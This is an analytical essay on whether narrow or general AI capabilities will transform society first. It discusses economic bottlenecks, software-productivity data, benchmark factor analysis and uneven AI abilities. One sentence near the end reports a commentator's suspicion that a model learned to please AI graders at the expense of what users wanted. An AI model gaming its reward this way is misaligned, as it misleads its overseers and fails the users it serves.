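The two sides of the disagreement match two of Forethought's three paths. The silent intelligence explosion starts with AI research, while the turbocharged economy starts with ordinary work, roughly as Epoch AI expects.

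Forethought doubts the silent path because it expects systems short of AGI to change a great deal. Today's systems already seem nearly capable enough for some important transformations. Technology also rarely advances in very large jumps, so there should be a period in which AI is powerful but still well short of AGI.

Slow adoption might prevent society from changing much in that period. The footnoted version of the article, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, replies that about a billion people used chatbots weekly about three years after ChatGPT appeared. It adds that some technologies matter even if few people use them directly. Few people handle satellite data, for example, but everyone who reads a weather forecast benefits from it. Journalists could similarly bring automated forecasts of political or economic events to the public.

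Forethought leans towards its remaining path, "epistemics first", at least before anything like superintelligent agents. It compares the possible effects with those of literacy, computers or liberal democracy. Computers fall short of Karnofsky's standard, so this path could come first by a looser standard without doing so by his.

METR's findings fit parts of more than one path. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from models that outsiders couldn't use, which fits the silent path. But hundreds of millions of people were using AI at the same time, so powerful AI is unlikely to arrive in a world much like the one before it. Forethought expects several transformations to build up together at different speeds. If so, which one comes first will depend on how much change a forecaster requires of each before saying it has happened.

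## The argument that one strong capability is not enough

Epoch AI doubts that automated AI research would accelerate without limit, because experiments would limit its pace once AI could do the thinking quickly. The same argument applies to the whole economy. If people need many kinds of work, making one of them almost instant may change little, because the others take as long as before. On this view, no single ability would transform society until AI had sped up most other work too.

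### Baumol's effect

In the 1960s, William Baumol pointed out that when productivity grows quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, the slow sectors limit overall growth. He and the economist William Bowen used a Schubert string quartet as an example. Playing it takes four musicians as long today as it did in Schubert's time, while factory workers now produce far more per hour. As factory wages rise, orchestras have to pay musicians more to keep them, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to a sector whose productivity hardly grows.

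Arjun Ramani, a journalist at *The Economist*, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, make this argument central to their essay for *The Gradient*. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't help with construction. Since an article is a poor substitute for a house, the economy might only double. They see a similar pattern in recent decades, when televisions and food became cheaper while healthcare and education took a larger share of people's income.

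Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research, where even if AI summarised papers, someone would still have to pipette at the laboratory bench. They conclude that AI must transform all essential sectors and all steps of innovation, or it will probably resemble past inventions. They accept that AI could be "transformative" in the way the internet was, a much weaker sense than Karnofsky's.

Ramani and Wang's conclusion is stronger than Baumol's effect alone can support, because how tightly a slow sector limits growth depends on how easily people can manage with less of its output. They acknowledge in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

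### The elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. For two equally weighted tasks, it is

Y = (½X₁^r + ½X₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done, and each ½ is a task's weight. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between the two tasks, and r is shorthand for the exponent. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(X₁X₂).

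If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, use grows more slowly than the price falls, so the cheaper task's share of spending shrinks; when σ is above 1, its share grows.

Suppose both tasks start at 1 and AI then speeds up the first task by a factor of 100. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 1, output is √100, or 10. If σ is 2, r is ½ and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

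These results assume that people spend as much time on each task as before. But someone who can finish a day's writing in minutes could spend the rest of the day on construction. The last column of the table shows the results if people divide their time optimally between the tasks.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if people's time stays where it was | Output if people divide their time in the best way |
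|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 51 |

Moving people to the slower task helps a good deal when σ is low, but output still rises far less than a hundredfold.

The result also depends on the weights, and half the economy is an unrealistically large share for one task. If a task accounts for 2% of spending and σ is 0.5, an unlimited amount of it would raise output by about 2%, or about 4% if the people who did it move to other work. A supporter of the narrow-first view therefore needs a task that accounts for a large share of the economy, can replace other tasks, or makes other tasks more productive, as research does.

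### Estimates and what they imply for growth

Economists have few direct estimates of how well tasks can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for σ, based on studies of how well capital can replace labour, which give values such as 0.3, 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat these values as upper limits on σ because firms can also replace workers by giving a whole task to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

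Computers provide further evidence. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became cheaper faster than its use grew, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

All this evidence comes from machines that each did a limited set of tasks, so it may not apply to AI systems that can move between tasks. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour combine. Its documentation describes this as "quite simplified" and states that the real relationship is expected to change over time.

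Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because the scarcest task then limits total output. To see how much this mattered in the past, they asked what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but their machines had kept improving. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain, would have lost about 87% of its growth between 1950 and 2023.

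Machines improved enormously at tasks they already did, but most of the growth depended on giving them more tasks. This is the best historical evidence that one strong capability is not enough. The exact figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

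They also simulated the future with a model in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

In that second simulation, bottlenecks delay explosive growth but don't prevent it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but with only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. He sees weak links mainly as a reason to expect transformation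 later, after AI has automated many tasks.

### Evidence from software

Software offers a direct test of the argument because researchers can count what developers produce at each stage. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes as a "commit", and submit commits for review in a "pull request". Eventually they publish a version of the project as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

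The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

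Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Part of this gap arises because they could not isolate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases. The 30% therefore reflects only the first two generations of tools, which raised commits by about 140%, still far more than releases. AI's wordy coding style may inflate the count of lines, but it can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

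Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next fits the autocomplete data best. Together with the weight they estimated for the earlier stage, that elasticity implies that even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59%. They call their model highly stylised and treat the estimate as suggestive.

Newer tools have already passed that limit. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of files changed by 187%, apparently because they also help with later stages. This supports the claim that the ability to write code was not enough by itself, but it also shows that a bottleneck can move within a few years. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in June 2022, and agents that could edit many files and run tests arrived in early 2025.

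More app releases have not led to more use, either. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces and found that the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be having a larger effect.

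There is less evidence from other fields. Demirer and colleagues cite a study which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

Testing is the slow step in developing medicines. Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team evaluating AI agents at Princeton University, notes in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. AI that finds promising drugs faster would give companies more to test without shortening the tests. It could still help substantially if its candidates failed less often, since more trials would then produce useful medicines.

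### From capability to use

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that no level of AI capability will bring sudden change by itself, because the effects also depend on products, adoption and institutions.

Narayanan describes four stages: models improve, developers turn them into products such as coding agents, some people start using them, and finally organisations, training and laws adapt. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners, for example, took 40 years to work out how to reorganise around electric power.

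Narayanan thinks even software development has barely begun this last stage. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that works and that someone can take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If it took no time, a team working the same hours could complete at most 1.5 times as many projects. He thinks the other two parts may even be growing as coding gets faster.

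Unreliability also slows adoption. An agent that completes 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70%, because people can give it those and do the rest themselves. It is much less useful if any task might fail. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

People can limit what an AI system does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no matter how capable a system is, it cannot do everything a medical researcher does if society won't let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that nobody can know when a system is released whether it will be transformative. Their argument implies that there may be no transformative tasks, since performing a task would never be enough by itself to have a transformative effect.

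Narayanan still considers AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, and he and Kapoor expect large effects long before AI resembles people in every respect. They also accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, which might cause some sudden changes.

The evidence supports their claim that AI needs complementary changes better than it supports their claim that those changes will take decades. They base the second claim on evidence from earlier technologies, and some kinds of AI use have spread quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code, a coding agent released in early 2025, had signed more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub by early 2026. This is early adoption in Narayanan's terms, so it doesn't show that whole organisations will adapt as fast.

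A capability can also start a transformation without being sufficient for it, and Karnofsky's rough definition requires only that it start one. Someone could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption and still ask which capability will start the transformation.

### Reorganising around a cheap input

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that people and firms change how they work when something becomes cheap. In the two-task example, people moved to the slower task. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a related effect in a model where task qualities multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time to do the others well.

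In their model, automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating others, and firms may have to automate several tasks together. Steady improvements in AI could then lead to sudden adoption. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add that the gains depend on where in a workflow the tasks AI can do are located. A firm may gain more from automating ten tasks in a row than from automating ten that people have to check and hand over one at a time.

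Investment can also flow towards the slowest tasks. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, capital moves towards those with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't let innovators concentrate on bottlenecks, although they would have strong reasons to. He adds that AI may act as a digital worker and relieve the model's main constraint, the slow growth of human labour.

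Reorganisation could also be faster than it was with electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that a flexible AI system might adapt itself to existing jobs, and that new companies that adopt it quickly could outcompete cautious ones.

These replies give better reason to expect transformation eventually than to expect it from a single capability. Moving people to the slow tasks helps only until everyone is working on them, and investing in a bottleneck helps only if machines can learn to do that work. A digital worker that can do whichever job is the bottleneck has many capabilities, so the replies fit the general-first view better than the narrow-first view.

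### Effects that bypass total output

Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by its effect on productivity, but Karnofsky's definition also covers surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government could use either to gain lasting control over other people without growing its economy much. Nuclear weapons changed international relations without first raising productivity.

Bottlenecks may even make AI's harms larger. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be very damaging. His example is someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

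In the two-task formula with σ at 0.5, speeding up one task 100 times only doubles output, but cutting that task to a hundredth of its former level reduces output by about 98% until people can respond. A narrow capability that could disable something essential might therefore have an enormous effect, even if equal progress in a useful direction would have a small one.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system's capability differs from its power, or ability to change the world, and that people decide how much power to give it. They also doubt that one country could keep a decisive lead, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones.

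The rapid spread of AI capabilities makes it less likely that one country will dominate, but it also gives more people access to dangerous capabilities, which makes Jones's scenario more likely. Limiting what AI systems are allowed to do helps less when the person in charge of the system wants to cause harm. Economic bottlenecks therefore provide little reassurance about military or political change. But an attack would not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense if society repaired the damage within a few years, however severe it was.

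### Lists of what AI cannot do

Ramani and Wang support their case with examples of what AI could not yet do, such as tying shoelaces. But a long list of missing abilities is weak evidence about AI's overall effects. People cannot read a million documents in an afternoon or copy their skills directly into a colleague, yet human economies grow. People built their economies around what they can do, and an economy with advanced AI could likewise develop around AI's strengths.

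The comparison is slightly uneven because today's economy consists largely of work that people can do. A task that AI can't do is therefore more likely to be essential to the economy than a task that people can't do. But people will still be available to do the tasks AI can't, so output could grow before AI can do everything.

The importance of an ability that AI lacks depends on how much work requires it, whether something else can replace it, and how many people can supply it. Few products depend on anyone tying a shoelace, and a manufacturer can use another fastening. Lacking the fine hand control needed to tie one is more serious, because construction and nursing also require that control.

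## Whether AI abilities rise together

The longer AI will lack an ability, the more that gap matters. If AI abilities rise together, the first system to perform a transformative task will probably be good at most other things too. If they rise separately, that system may still be weak at many tasks, including some that people find easy. Test scores suggest that AI abilities do tend to rise together, but two abilities can do so and still be at very different levels, so the first transformative system could still be weak at some tasks.

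### How researchers measure co-movement

A simple way to test whether AI abilities rise together is to rank models on two benchmarks and compare the rankings. Epoch AI did this for pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model that leads in mathematics will usually rank near the top in coding too.

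Factor analysis extends the idea to many benchmarks at once. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread across models. They then treat each rescaled score, z, as

z = λg + e.

Here g is the model's level on a hidden general factor, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor (its "loading"), and e is whatever the factor doesn't explain. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, this first component captures a share of

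(1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%.

Psychologists have studied human abilities in this way since 1904, and the first component of people's scores on a set of tests typically captures 40–60% of the variation. For AI models, it usually captures more. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores from a public leaderboard, including four benchmarks that stand in for paid work or tasks with many steps. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used a smaller set of older benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered more models, *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a large but incomplete collection of scores.

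| Study | Models | Tests | Share captured by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 74.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

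Although these shares aren't strictly comparable, all five analyses found one dominant dimension. Zhu's is a share of the variation the benchmarks have in common, while the others are shares of all variation. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. Zhu and the neuropsychological study used data from the same leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be.

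Earlier work was less consistent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that affected every benchmark, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few of the relevant abilities. Results also depend on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) kept eight, under a looser rule than Zhu's.

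### What a dominant factor leaves out

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will be strongly correlated in any sample that spans several years. To see how much release date contributes to this pattern, Zhu and Krakauer each estimated how scores on each benchmark rise with release date, removed that trend, and analysed what was left. The first factor's share of the variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's data and from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's. Zhu's estimate of the drop is imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

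The original shares are evidence on whether the field's abilities rise over the same years, and the adjusted shares are evidence on whether a model that is ahead of its contemporaries in one ability is also ahead in others. Both questions matter for predicting what the first transformative system will be like, and the answer to both so far is mostly yes.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component captured 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. It captured 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change, and Zhu found a strong general factor in data from July 2026.

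After Krakauer subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation, but most of it is arithmetic. When five benchmarks depend about equally on a factor, as these do, subtracting it pushes the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions, and simple arithmetic problems with short programming tasks, which suggests some real grouping of abilities apart from the general factor.

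Zhu tested whether a model's scores on the four work benchmarks can be predicted from its other scores. A single average of the other benchmarks explained about 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 81%. Under another family of statistical methods, the three factors did worse than the single average, though those methods predicted less well overall. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance. So a model that does better than other models on academic tests will probably also do better on these stand-ins for office work.

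A single dominant factor across benchmarks doesn't mean that a model good at mathematics will also do office work well. Factor analysis begins by rescaling every benchmark to the same average, which discards the information about whether models are strong or weak on it. If every model were superhuman at mathematics and very bad at bookkeeping, but the models better at mathematics were also slightly better at bookkeeping, the analysis could still find a single dominant factor.

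### Rising together while far apart

Suppose two abilities both double every four months and one starts 16 times ahead of the other. The table gives each ability's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

| Months from the start | Stronger ability | Weaker ability |
|---|---|---|
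| 0 | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 32 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 8 hours |
| 16 | 256 hours | 16 hours |

The two abilities reach the same level 16 months apart, because a 16-fold gap takes four doublings to close. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the gap. A thousandfold gap would mean a delay of about 40 months.

On a logarithmic scale, the two abilities in the table are perfectly correlated, so a single factor would explain all the variation. This would still be true if the weaker ability doubled only every eight months, because both abilities would still rise along straight lines. The weaker one would then take 32 months to reach 16 hours, and the gap would keep widening. A dominant factor therefore doesn't show that abilities are close together, or even that they are rising at the same rate.

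If a transformative task required the stronger ability at 64 hours and nothing from the weaker one, a system in the table could perform it after eight months, when the weaker ability was still at 4 hours. If the task required both abilities at 64 hours, the system couldn't perform it until month 24, when its stronger ability would have reached 1,024 hours, far more than the task needed. Either way, the first system to perform the task would have very unbalanced abilities, despite perfect co-movement. Co-movement limits how long the imbalance can last, provided that the weaker ability is improving at a similar rate.

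### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known measure that reduces a model's abilities to a single number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses models tested on several benchmarks to place all the benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if no useful benchmark covers both.

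Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the central formula:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α were 0.1, for example, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%.

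The formula assumes that a model has the same C on every benchmark, so it predicts that a model with a higher C than another will do better on all of them. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at using a computer gets a C somewhere in between, and its unevenness appears only as prediction error. The index works because those errors are fairly small for most models. But Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own domain, so a narrow system that is about to transform its field could have an unremarkable score.

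The scale is also partly a convention. Epoch AI fixed it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of time horizon, so the 20 points between those models would correspond to about a 16-fold difference. Epoch AI intends equal gains to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

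Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These scores are useful for measuring how uneven one model's abilities are relative to other models. They can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering, because the method makes both versions rise at the pace of the general index.

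According to The Indian Express, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to find that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This doesn't mean that every ability is improving twice as fast, because abilities with few benchmarks hardly affect the index.

### Measuring unevenness directly

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures how uneven AI's abilities are relative to people's by comparing AI with a well-educated adult, one ability at a time. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the main psychological account of how human mental abilities relate to one another, and adapts its tests from those that psychologists give to people.

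The resulting profiles were highly uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the systems as strong in areas that depend on knowledge but critically deficient in more basic abilities, especially storing long-term memories. A system that can't learn continually has to relearn its context in every interaction. Developers can partly compensate by using the system's strengths, but *A Definition of AGI* argues that such workarounds fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. These workarounds can also make a system look more balanced than it is.

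The systems in those profiles date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The method remains useful, but someone who wants a single score must still decide how much a strength can make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the overall score with different averaging exponents, which changes how much weak abilities count. If a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, its ordinary average is 82, its geometric mean is about 72 and its harmonic mean is 50. Choosing an exponent resembles the economists' question of how well one task can substitute for another, and the right exponent depends on the task the system has to do.

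*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison, in which AI systems and a sample of people take the same tests of ten mental faculties. It distinguishes systems that score below the human median on at least one faculty from those that exceed it on all ten and those that reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Its example scores are hypothetical, but real scores would show directly whether the weakest faculties were catching up.

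A profile of ten broad abilities still doesn't show unevenness within each one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that are highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, which users can't easily tell apart. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other irregularities that researchers have reported. Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, extra reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, and performance can collapse as problems become more complex.

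### Mathematics in 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. In a run by Epoch AI with a fixed budget, it solved 2 (2.9%) of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Each of Astra's percentages depends on the difficulty of the test as well as the ability of the model, so they don't show that Astra is much better at exam mathematics than at general knowledge, or that it is worse still at research. In the ECI formula with α at 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 in every area would score 97.6%, 57.2% and 2.9% on benchmarks with difficulties of about 123, 157 and 195. These difficulties are invented, but they show that one level of ability could produce all three scores.

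The lowest score looks better when compared with what people had achieved. No one was known to have solved any of the Erdős problems, so solving two is arguably more impressive than a near-perfect score on problems whose answers someone already knew. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was among the events that alarmed many in the AI industry that November. Such a proof was Yudkowsky's example of a feat that would not have a decisive impact.

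### Cyber

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that AI's cyber abilities were rising faster than the earlier trend. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

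In December, US government agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This followed what Zvi, in *AI #197*, called a big deal in cryptography. The details were still unclear, so the episode is weak evidence about AI's abilities. The Institute's finding is more useful because it suggests that one ability can improve faster than its earlier trend while most benchmarks continue to rise together.

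### Office work and judgement

Results on long pieces of work are more mixed. In MirrorCode, AI models rebuild real programs from scratch, some with tens of thousands of lines of code, and can work alone for weeks. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on about one project in six. Like the mathematics scores, these two figures can't be compared directly.

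In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes giving a new Anthropic model several open-ended projects. Asked to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to build a service for equipment sellers. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he ended the test before the model had to run the business. When he asked for original research, the model found a good question and suitable data, but its paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

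When Mollick asked a model for a website to make a famously hard poetry course enjoyable, the first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't identify them itself. He calls this "Jagged AGI" and says the remaining gaps are mainly in taste and judgement. These were one user's informal trials, but Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's newest model, which could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted.

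METR has tested judgement more systematically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the harder tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

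But the models' judgement was improving. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produced test designs that METR rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is what one would expect if judgement were rising along with other abilities from a lower starting point. The ratings don't measure how many months judgement lags behind, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

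OpenAI found a similar gap between METR's original tasks and tasks from its own employees, with its models doing better on METR's. The METR tasks were easier, and also simpler to check, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

### Why the abilities are uneven

One explanation is that developers can train AI most effectively where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well for mathematics and code, and plausibly for cybersecurity, where a program can test whether an attack succeeded. It is harder to train a model to choose a research direction this way, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good. Developers can use another AI system as the judge, but Zvi suspects that Astra 6.2 learned to score well with AI graders at the expense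 of what users wanted.

This explanation fits the broad pattern in 2026 better than any other, but it can't be complete. The agents on the Remote Labor Index failed at transcribing music, even though a computer could check a transcription against the original score. More likely, they failed because developers had not put much effort into training models to do it.

Training data is another possible explanation. Mineault (2026) argues in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, learning throughout life and reading social situations. If so, models would learn these abilities poorly from text and other records of what people do, however much data developers collected. Mineault proposes training on large sets of brain data, which don't yet exist. The strongest form of this explanation,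 that nothing else could supply the missing abilities, looks doubtful given the recent improvement in judgement. A weaker form, that models learn these abilities more slowly, fits the evidence.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* also points to the role of training data. For most of its eight skills, a larger model had little advantage, and high scores reflected a match between the skill, the data and the model's design. Unevenness can also arise within a single task. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a small network to make predictions that depended on sums it had to work out for itself. It learned some sums better than others, which explained some but not all of its failures. The network is far simpler than a language model, but the experiment shows how poor learning of one hidden step can cause errors that look arbitrary from outside.

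Developers' priorities are the third candidate, and Epoch AI found some evidence of them in its benchmark data. Besides general capability, its analysis found a second, much smaller component, which it named "Claudiness". Models scored high on this component if they were good at office-like tasks and computer use but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's public emphasis on agents that write software.

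Epoch AI asks why one dimension explains so much. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving a model at one thing improves it at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence, according to Epoch AI.

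In a deep world, a developer could hardly make the first transformative system brilliant at one transformative task without also making it good at most others. In a contingent world, a company or government could choose a task and pay to develop that ability sooner, while other abilities remained far behind. The imbalance would then depend on who was paying and what they wanted, and past correlations between benchmarks would not predict it well.

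Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained them to do. If the scores still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

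## Defining a transformative task for a forecast

How much a system's weak abilities matter depends on the task, so anyone who predicts that a narrow system will come first has to specify that task. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, as AI that "precipitates" a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, is too loose to do this. Forecasters have proposed more exact targets, but their predicted dates for reaching them range from 2028 to 2098.

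### Problems with the broad terms

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague even when people try to measure it. A critic of Karnofsky's later work on forecasting pointed out that the world economy almost tripled between about 1760 and 1840, but grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. By total growth, the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution, and software arguably helped cause that growth. One answer is that each period should be compared with the one before it, since growth was very slow before 1760 and already fast by 1940. That seems the better reading, though the definition doesn't require it.

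"Precipitates" is ambiguous about which system counts. Suppose the AI of 2025 would take ten years to transform society if AI progress then stopped, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 systems would set off the transition, but the 2025 systems could have done so too. Some forecasters think existing AI would eventually transform society without further progress. On a loose reading, which counts any system capable of this, they would have to say transformative AI is already here, although they expect later systems to bring the change about much faster.

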